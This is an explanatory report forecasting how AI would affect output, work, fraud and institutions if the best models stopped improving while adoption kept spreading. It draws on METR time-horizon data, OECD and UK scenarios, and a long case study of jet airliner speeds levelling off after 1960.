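# Forecasting AI's Effects on Society if the Best Models Stop Improving but Their Use Keeps Spreading

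## What does it mean to forecast AI's effects with capability held still?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) models have become more capable and their use has spread. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of planning scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, reports that in March 2024 leading models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 4 minutes, working on their own and succeeding roughly half the time. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a survey analysis from the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, reports that the share of working-age Americans who use generative AI (models that produce text, images or code on request) rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026.

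Forecasting AI's effects with capability held still means predicting what would happen to output, jobs, institutions and the dangers of AI if models stopped improving but people kept adopting them. Models are still improving quickly in December 2026, so any such forecast is conditional on progress stopping.

The answer also depends on when capability stops improving. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), describes a scenario in which progress stalls soon after 2025 while people keep adopting existing systems and building applications on them. In that scenario, models stall at software tasks of about four hours, double what they could manage when the paper was written. By February 2026, models could manage tasks three times as long as that limit. A forecast that took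 the stalling point literally would now assume models worse than those that already exist.

### The terms

*Frontier capability* means what the most capable AI models can do, whether or not the public can use them. If a laboratory has a private model that can build a small firm's payroll system overnight, that ability is part of frontier capability, even if the firm has only a free chatbot that drafts emails. A *plateau* is a period of years in which frontier capability barely rises. If a plateau lasted four years, the best assistant at the end would plan a family holiday about as well as the best one at the start. The *plateau level* is frontier capability when the plateau begins.

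*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing technology to more users, more uses and deeper use. For example, a dental receptionist might start using a chatbot for reminder letters and later use it for insurance claims, and a nearby practice might sign up a year later. The *adoption rate* is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and *intensity of use* is how much of an adopter's work or activity involves it. Economists often call these the extensive and intensive margins, as Brookings does. If twelve of the twenty people in an office asked a chatbot something this week, the adoption rate is 60%. If they only used it to polish an occasional email, the intensity is close to zero.

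American workplaces look a little like that office. The St. Louis Fed describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI on the job, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

*Second-order effects* come from how people and institutions reorganise around a technology, rather than from its direct use. AI that writes cover letters saves applicants an evening, which is a direct effect. If employers then receive five hundred good letters for every job, they may stop reading them and hire by referral instead. That second-order effect would hurt applicants without connections. The consultancy McKinsey gives the older example of electricity, which companies first sold as a replacement for gas lighting. Refrigeration came later and changed how people produce, transport and buy food.

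*Capability overhang* is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. For example, someone has an overhang if they pay for an assistant that could reconcile a year of household accounts but only ask it for recipes. The term is more contentious than the others. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them, while its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what the tools can do with the value people get from them. As evidence, OpenAI reports that among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. But OpenAI sells those subscriptions, and the amount of reasoning people use is only a rough measure of how much they benefit. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026),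 suspects that people talk about a gap to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market fit.

The dispute matters because growth in use during a plateau has to come from the overhang. If people leave abilities unused because they lack training, permission or habit, use can deepen for years without a better model. More time will not help much if the reason is that the output needs too much checking. Both reasons seem to apply. The St. Louis Fed found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% predicted by a common measure of what AI could do in such jobs. These jobs center on sensitive records, and a better model would not remove the privacy rules. But workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so part of the gap probably closes with practice.

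### From a model to an effect

An accounting identity connects a fixed model to its effects:

effect = share of tasks the model can do × adoption rate × intensity of use × effect per use − adaptation

The share of tasks that AI can feasibly do depends mostly on the level at which capability plateaus. *Intensity* here means the fraction of those tasks for which an adopter uses the model. Multiplying the share of feasible tasks by intensity gives the share of an adopter's hours that involve AI, which is the figure surveys collect. *Adaptation* covers the changes in defences, rules, skills and habits by which a society reduces harm from a technology it has. Adaptation is zero when the effect being forecast is simply time saved.

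Suppose, for illustration, that a model can help with half of all working hours and cuts the time for whatever it helps with by 25%.

| | Workers who use AI | Share of feasible hours in which they use it | Share of all their hours | Saving across all workers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, shallow use | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.125% |
| Wide, deep use | 60% | 60% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Everyone, wherever feasible | 100% | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |

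The first row is 10% × 5% × 25%, and the second is 60% × 30% × 25%. Adoption and intensity each rise sixfold, so the same model saves 36 times as many hours. The last row shows the most that more use of the same kind can save. A model that could help with more tasks, or save more time on each, would raise that limit.

Real figures lie between the first two rows. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. It assisted 6.3% of all work hours, or roughly 16% of users' hours, and saved 2.2% of all work hours. Users estimated how many additional hours the same work would have taken without AI, and their answers imply that an assisted hour does the work of about an hour and twenty minutes, close to the 25% saving in the example. The share of hours saved was 1.4%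 in late 2024, according to the underlying data series, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Models have improved since then, so the rise does not reflect diffusion alone.

Saving workers time also does not necessarily increase output. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who run the survey, point out in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) that workers may spend the saved time on leisure at work if their employers do not know about it. This benefits the workers but does not raise measured productivity.

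Adaptation can reduce a harm by more than wider use of AI increases it. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that AI can write any fraudulent message and makes each one it writes 50% more likely to succeed. When 20% of fraudsters use it for half of their messages, successful frauds rise by 5%. When 80% use it for 90% of their messages, successful frauds rise by 36%. If banks then start phoning customers before large transfers, and this stops 40% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, there will be about 82 successful frauds for every 100 before AI, even though the model hasn't changed.

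The identity's factors are not independent. The keenest adopters may be those with the most to gain, in which case the effect per use falls as adoption widens, though practice pushes it up. The identity also multiplies only over today's tasks, so it will miss any second-order effects that change which tasks exist.

### Why forecasters separate capability from diffusion

Most forecasts of AI's effects combine what AI systems will be able to do and how widely they will be used into one number. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, calls such predictions "joint forecasts" of AI capabilities and their diffusion into the economy. One person may expect little extra growth because they think the models will disappoint. Another may expect the same growth because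 they think the models will be excellent but firms will be slow to adopt them. News that capabilities had plateaued should change only the second person's forecast.

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under three scenarios that each fixed AI's capability in 2030, and told respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could still delay its use. Experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

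Two of GO-Science's scenarios illustrate how AI's effects can differ at the same level of capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score on a five-point scale. In Slow Burn, legal, social and safety worries limit what people let AI do, so adoption and job displacement both score 1, while defences mostly keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, businesses turn to cheap *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Adoption and displacement both score 3, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Experts wrote these differences into the scenarios, so they are assumptions, not findings. Even the lowest capability score stands for systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

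Capability and the spread of AI can't be fully separated, because capability can affect how fast AI spreads. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that would match people across most cognitive work, treats the speed of social change after such AI arrives as a separate crux. People who expect fast change argue that such capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow change reply that regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure take time however good the models are. If models stopped improving before reaching that level, the argument that they could handle their own deployment would no longer apply, leaving weaker arguments for fast change, such as competitive pressure and the quick uptake of chatbots so far.

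The meaning of a plateau also depends on how capability is defined. Karger and colleagues count a capability as achieved only when AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans, so by their standard a price cut can be a gain in capability. This report counts price cuts as part of diffusion, so prices can keep falling during a plateau.

### Four kinds of plateau

In a *total freeze*, the models, their prices and the software they run in all stay the same. People still learn, firms still reorganise and rules still catch up, so adoption, intensity of use and second-order effects all keep growing. They have a lot of room to grow. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function, but outside a small group of high performers only about a quarter had redesigned workflows around it. However, uses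 that are too expensive when the freeze begins stay too expensive. Engineers are unlikely to all stop work at once, so this case is mainly useful as a lower bound on AI's effects.

In a *frontier-only plateau*, the best models stop improving but the rest of the industry keeps advancing. Prices fall, small models catch up with large ones, and programmers improve the software around the models. An OECD index in *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) shows quality-adjusted prices of language models falling by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Competition at an advancing frontier drove some of that fall, so prices might fall more slowly in a plateau. Better software can matter as much as price. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) compares two automated research systems that both used Claude Opus 4.8. Experts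 rejected both papers from one system, while reviewers judged papers from the other to be on a par with accepted conference papers. The tasks differed, and the second system's builders ran its evaluation, so the comparison at most suggests that software made the difference.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also expect that AI-produced research would keep growing for a while after capability stopped improving, because a fixed capability gets cheaper each year and running the same model with more computation produces more results. A plateau might even speed up work on the surrounding software, because few engineers have reason to spend a year getting the most out of a model when a better one arrives every few months. So every factor in the identity can rise during a frontier-only plateau, including, within limits, the share of tasks that AI can do. Misuse also becomes cheaper as the cost of using a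 given capability falls.

With a *withheld frontier*, laboratories keep building stronger models but use them only internally, so only the public sees a plateau. Some capability is already out of public reach. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how, in September 2026, about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Public use would spread much as in a frontier-only plateau, but a few companies would continue scientific discovery and AI research internally and keep their advantage over everyone else. A single release could end the public's plateau overnight.

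A *legal halt* comes from a law or an international agreement. Hobbs and colleagues say policy could cause a stall, on purpose or by accident. If the law forbids only the training of larger models, existing ones can still spread and get cheaper. If it also restricts use in hospitals or schools, diffusion slows too. Under either rule, the public caution that produced the law may keep people from using AI. Researchers would still know how to resume development, so repeal could bring a sudden jump in capability.

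From here on, "plateau" without a qualifier means a frontier-only plateau. This is the most likely form of a stall with technical causes, because companies that can no longer sell a better model can still compete on price and products, as developers do in GO-Science's Slow Burn. The definition doesn't specify the plateau level, so most of the first factor in the identity also remains undetermined.

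## Could the best AI models stop improving, and at what level?

Many technologies have improved for decades and then stopped. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers eleven measures of technical performance, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the land speed record and the longest bridge span. AI Impacts counted 18 plateaus, which lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21. The 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years.

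These figures give a crude base rate. With 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress (23 × 20), a technology that was still improving had roughly a 4% chance of stopping in any given year, or about 15% over four years.

The true figure for AI could be well above or below that. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistics. In two of the 18, the energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly. The series came from a 1981 book of case studies and the group's own research on sudden technological jumps, so they are not a random sample, and none covers computers. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI by more than 100 experts.

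The average length of 21 years is uncertain too. It may be too long for a typical pause, since none of the plateaus is shorter than five years, perhaps because shorter pauses are hard to see on a graph. But it may also be too short, because tractor efficiency and the altitude record for crewed flight were still flat when their data ended, so those plateaus may have lasted longer than the data show.

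AI Impacts suggests several causes of plateaus but does not test them against each series. Some technologies reach physical limits. Wars and regulation can redirect research, and cheap fuel gives engineers less reason to build an efficient tractor. Devendra Sahal argued in his 1981 book that engineers refine one basic design until they reach its best version, and that progress restarts when someone finds a new design. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times more intense in 16 years, and then the record stood for 19 years. So rapid progress in AI does not rule out a plateau.

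### What could stop progress

Developers improve their largest models partly by training them with more computation and more data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Such runs already cost around $500 million in computation alone, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The analyses they cite suggest that chip production and energy supply could support this growth until about 2030. Developers may also exhaust high-quality text later this decade, according to an estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report adds that models might instead learn from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations or in the real world.

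Local politics could limit computation sooner than physics does. In November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). The article mainly covers AI100, an assessment of the field that Stanford University commissions from a panel of experts every five years. The panel concludes that scaling, or using ever more computation and data, is running short of new high-quality data, and that computation for the best models costs too much. It does not predict that progress will stop, but expects developers to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

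Investors could also lose patience. The AI100 panel says that spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier investment booms, while AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that the effective computation available for AI grows about 11-fold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, larger investments 2.5, and more efficient algorithms 3. If investment stopped growing, effective computation would still grow 4.5-fold a year. A fall in spending would do more damage. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies use most of their computing budgets for research and development, so cuts would also slow the search for better algorithms.

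Even with unlimited money, each increase in computation might improve models less. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, exponential growth in computation produces only linear progress. In August 2025 there seemed to be some evidence for this. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, pointed out that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps in ability.

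A laboratory might also finish a better model and decide not to release it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These fears are not company policy, but OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If the companies kept training but withheld the results, the best models would be available only inside the companies.

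Courts could force a halt on any developer within their jurisdiction. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (*Claims Journal*, 2026). The suit is evidence that a legal halt has organised supporters, but it is little evidence of whether a judge would grant one. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so a plateau that began this way might last only until developers elsewhere caught up.

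### Is progress slowing now?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it can't measure it. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

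A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Its chance of success averages about 50% on two-hour tasks but varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone like a new hire, who doesn't know the project yet.

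Horizons have grown faster over time. By Greenblatt's figures, they historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or a tenfold increase every year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

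The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' early tenfold gains were therefore smaller achievements than their more recent ones.

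METR's trend and the AI100 panel's warning are compatible because the panel mainly describes the inputs to AI models, while METR measures what the models can do. Even if each gain in computation costs more, developers can still build better models by finding better algorithms, which is how the panel expects progress to come. The panel's complaint about missing returns is also as much about use as capability, since a model that can finish a day's programming can still bring in little revenue if few firms have reorganised around it.

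But the trend can't show where progress will end. METR says an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, fits its data poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's graph could look the same whether a plateau were one month away or thirteen.

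The horizons also cover only work whose results a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes how METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use. The staff judged no model's tests good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close and every model had been clearly below the standard a year earlier. Developers train models heavily through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. This works best when success is easy to score, so models could stop improving at judgment while still improving at programming.

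Performance on everyday work is lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam's ratios compare messy work with projections from tidy tests, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but they do show that a single number can't describe a plateau level.

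Forecasters who expected slower progress have mostly had to revise their views. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's latest figure of 27 hours is closer to her first guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable. In September, Kebande (2026) argued in *The End of AI Exponentiation* that AI was entering a phase of friction from 2025 onwards, citing limits on data, computing power and energy. Kebande's evidence concerns those inputs, while the time horizons METR measures have been doubling faster since 2025.

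AI might postpone a plateau by helping researchers get around shortages. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That finding is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes the redactions, adds that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

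### The OECD's stall scenario

Bengio and colleagues expand on the OECD scenario in which progress stalls soon after 2025. In their account, the stall happens because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, computing power runs short, investment drops or algorithmic breakthroughs fail to arrive. They compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

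In the scenario, the AI models of 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours. They are unreliable and make things up, so people need to write detailed prompts, supply context and review the results. They can't robustly learn new skills, form memories or stay coherent over long, complex tasks, and they cope badly with changing physical or social surroundings.

Part of this description is already out of date. The best models' horizons exceed three working days, and models can stay coherent through very long projects when software can check the result. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI rewrote Bun, a 500,000-line set of programming tools, in another programming language in under two weeks.

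Other parts still hold. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own capability index, met the standard the research institute expects of its employees on real tasks there. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as having fixed parameters, so they don't keep learning from their work as an employee does. They also say that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. A stall scenario written in December 2026 would therefore have to include much longer tasks but could keep most of the OECD's list of weaknesses.

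### What a plateau would have frozen in

If progress had stopped at the end of 2023, people would now be spreading and refining models like GPT-4, which could draft a letter, summarise a report or write a short piece of code. In October 2023, the best model tested on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, fixed about 2% of the bugs. A month later, GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 65% for experts in the relevant field. In March 2024, leading models' time horizon was still only about four minutes.

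Models frozen two years later would have been very different. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Leading models beat experts with PhDs on the hardest GPQA questions and had earned gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Scores on a vetted subset of SWE-bench had risen from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to OODA Loop's summary of Stanford's AI Index. But the models still miscounted objects in pictures and failed to recover from basic mistakes in long tasks.

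If the best models stopped improving in December 2026, they would still have the 27-hour horizon and could still translate a large program from one programming language to another. They could also settle research questions like the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that proof-checking software has certified the AI's proof and that human experts have reviewed it. Genewein and colleagues also cite AI runs that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

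The difference would matter to an ordinary firm, such as an accountancy practice that wants to replace its twenty-year-old billing software. With the models of 2023, a programmer could ask what a confusing function does and get a draft of a new one. With those of 2025, the programmer could hand over one module at a time and check each result. With today's, the programmer might hand over the whole job, if good tests could show whether the new software produced the same bills. More staff training and cheaper access would help in all three cases, but they wouldn't make the 2023 models able to do the whole job.

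Even a few months of model progress can make a measurable difference. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI because speed is easy to measure.

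The plateau level also determines which expensive tasks would later become cheap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if a plateau slowed this decline, abilities that only a laboratory can afford when progress stops could reach small firms and criminals within a decade.

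A later plateau would leave the best models much more capable. At METR's current doubling time, the length of software tasks they can do roughly triples every six months, so if they stopped improving in June 2027, they would be able to do tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks.

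## What changed after jet airliners stopped getting faster?

The *International AI Safety Report* compares a stall in AI to airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960. Airliners are a useful case because statisticians have counted passengers, flights and crashes ever since.

Up to the Boeing 707, almost every generation of airliner was faster than the last. In the 1920s the Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h, according to Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski that compares jets with the internet. The Geography of Transport Systems, an online textbook, lists the Douglas DC-3 of 1935 at 346 km/h and the DC-7 of 1953, one of the last big propeller airliners, at 555 km/h. The Boeing 707, which Pan Am began flying between New York and Paris in October 1958, flew at 897 km/h. The textbook lists similar speeds for the Boeing 747 of 1970 (907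 km/h) and the 787 of 2012 (902 km/h).

Cegłowski says the 787 is slower than the 707. That is true if the 707 cruised at close to 600 mph (about 965 km/h), the speed given in Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957), an article published before the plane had carried any passengers. By the textbook's figures, the 787 is only 5 km/h faster. Either way, passengers gained practically no speed from half a century of engineering, and some journeys now take longer because airlines schedule extra time for crowded airports.

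### Why speed stopped rising

In the 1960s Britain and France were developing Concorde, the Soviet Union was developing the Tu-144, and President Kennedy had announced an American supersonic programme, for which Boeing designed the 2707 to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. Ammous (2017) recounts in *Slowdown* that airlines had ordered 122 of the Boeing aircraft by 1969, but Congress cut the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. Concorde, which flew at Mach 2.04 (just over twice the speed of sound), was in service from January 1976 until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France operated it, with seven aircraft each.

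Fuel use was a large part of why airliners stopped getting faster. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. The turbofan engines on ordinary airliners are most efficient between 400 and 620 mph, according to Mental Floss's *Why Planes Don’t Fly Any Faster Than They Did in the 1960s*, while Concorde burned 46.85 pounds of fuel per mile and had only 100 seats.

Noise was another problem. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, and the US Air Force flew over Oklahoma City for six months to find out how much residents minded. Campaigners helped end the American programme, and governments banned supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes like New York to Los Angeles.

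Demand for supersonic flights was also weak. Knut Hammarskjöld, who ran the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), admitted in *The Air Transport Industry* (1969) that the economics of supersonic aircraft were "still not what the airlines would like". He expected higher supersonic fares to limit the extra traffic. Cegłowski argues that ordinary jets were already good enough, since hardly anyone had a pressing reason to halve a six-hour flight.

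Ammous blames government control and regulation, not economics, for the end of supersonic travel. He points out that Concorde's makers never filled more than 100 orders and that Britain and France refused to consider Virgin's offer to buy the fleet. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that the first designs were too big and inefficient, and that the overland ban then ruined the business case. Boom wants to sell supersonic airliners, so it benefits if people believe the obstacles were temporary.

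The ban can't be the whole explanation, because it still allowed supersonic flights over the oceans, yet no other airline adopted Concorde. But it did close the overland routes that could have let manufacturers spread their development costs over more aircraft. Engineers knew how to build faster planes, as the SR-71 spy plane showed when it reached 3,530 km/h in 1976. Airliners stayed at around 900 km/h because airlines couldn't make money by going faster.

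### What kept changing

According to Hammarskjöld, the world's airlines carried 24 million passengers in 1948 and 263 million in 1968. IndexMundi's *World*, which copies yearly statistics from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, covers the next half-century. The last column below is passengers divided by flights.

| Year | Passengers (millions) | Flights (millions) | Passengers per flight |
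|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 310 | 9.4 | 33 |
| 1980 | 642 | 10.7 | 60 |
| 1990 | 1,025 | 14.6 | 70 |
| 2000 | 1,674 | 22.0 | 76 |
| 2010 | 2,628 | 29.6 | 89 |
| 2019 | 4,558 | 39.2 | 116 |

Passenger numbers grew almost 15-fold, because airlines ran about four times as many flights and carried about three and a half times as many people on each. The 747 helped raise the number of people per flight without flying faster. Hammarskjöld put its productive capacity at about two and a half times that of a 707. In 2025 airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

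Air travel grew more slowly after jet airliners stopped getting faster. Passenger-miles (one passenger flown one mile) rose by about 14% a year between 1950 and 1970, from 17.4 billion to 237.4 billion, according to *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*. ICAO counted 9,098 billion passenger-kilometres in 2024, or about 5,650 billion passenger-miles, which implies growth of roughly 6% a year since 1970. The true rate is a little lower because the 1970 figure leaves out the Soviet Union. Even so, the increase in annual passenger-miles between 1970 and 2024 was about 25 times the increase between 1950 and 1970.

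More people flew, and those who flew did so more often. Ausrotas (1982), in *The U.S. Aviation System to the Year 2000*, reports that 33% of American adults had flown by 1962, 54% by 1972 and 65% by 1981. The number of people who had ever flown rose from 36 million to 94 million, about 2.6-fold, while passenger numbers rose about fivefold between 1960 and 1980. The average person who had flown was therefore taking roughly twice as many flights. In the terms used for AI, the adoption rate had begun to slow, and much of the growth now came from more intensive use. Ausrotas drew the same conclusion and expected airlines to depend increasingly on frequent travellers.

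Air travel still had much room to grow outside the United States. China had 776 million passengers in 2025, second only to the 890 million in the United States, according to ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 World Air Transport Statistics*. India had 218 million, though its population is about four times that of the US.

Lower fares explain part of this. Hammarskjöld reports that the cheapest normal return ticket between New York and London fell from $711 in 1951 to $420 in 1969. US consumer prices rose by about 40% over those years, so the real price fell by nearly 60%. Faster and larger aircraft caused part of that fall, but fares seem to have kept falling afterwards. The $420 fare would be about $2,700 in 2014 money, and in 2014 Cegłowski paid around $1,000 to fly from Switzerland to San Francisco, a much longer trip. That is only one ticket, but Ammous also accepts that flying has become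 cheaper, even though he thinks aviation has regressed. Hammarskjöld cites a European study in which a 10% cut in the real price of a journey raised private travel by 16%. If every further 10% cut had the same effect, halving the price would raise the number of trips about 2.7-fold.

Fuel use per passenger fell too. The 787 burns 70% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than the first 707, according to energy scholar Vaclav Smil's column *60 Years Ago This Month* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018). It also has almost twice the range.

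Flying became far safer, even as traffic grew. According to Ausrotas, US domestic airlines had 0.93 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1960. ICAO counted 296 deaths worldwide in 2024, or about 0.005 per 100 million passenger-miles. At the 1960 rate, more than 50,000 people would have died in 2024's traffic. These comparisons somewhat overstate the improvement, because 1960 was the worst year for American accidents since 1951.

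In 2025 there were four fatal accidents on 38 million flights, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. One crash accounted for 260 of the year's 387 deaths, so yearly totals can change sharply even when the underlying risk does not. ICAO credits the long-run improvement to decades of work by governments and industry on identifying risks, learning from accidents and strengthening oversight. This work is a form of adaptation, and in aviation it far outpaced diffusion.

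### Second-order effects of speed and of traffic

Faster travel by jet changed where Americans invented things. In *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, Pauly and Stipanicic (2021) digitised the flight schedules of major US airlines from 1951 to 1966 and found the fastest route between every pair of airports. Travel time from New York to San Francisco fell from 11 hours to 5 hours 35 minutes, and travel time between places more than 2,000 km apart fell by 41% on average.

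Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so a citation from a laboratory in Los Angeles to one in Boston is a sign that knowledge has travelled. Pauly and Stipanicic then followed the same pairs of research establishments over time to see whether citations between them rose more where travel time fell more. In the latest version of *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, shorter journeys explain 30% of the increase in citations over these long distances.

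Pauly and Stipanicic's results barely changed when they recalculated travel times as if airlines had kept their original routes and flown each year's average aircraft on all of them. They needed this check because airlines might have put jets first on routes where business ties were already growing, which would make jets look more important than they were. That concern is also smaller because the regulator of the time controlled fares and routes, and because 90% of the time saved came from faster aircraft.

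In their 2024 draft, faster travel also explains 35% of the gap in patent growth between the South and West, which were catching up, and the older centres in the Northeast and Midwest. The draft attributes about 80% of all patent growth in the period to better access to knowledge. That is harder to believe, because American research budgets were also rising quickly. Since the study compares places with each other, it can better show where invention moved than how much it grew in total.

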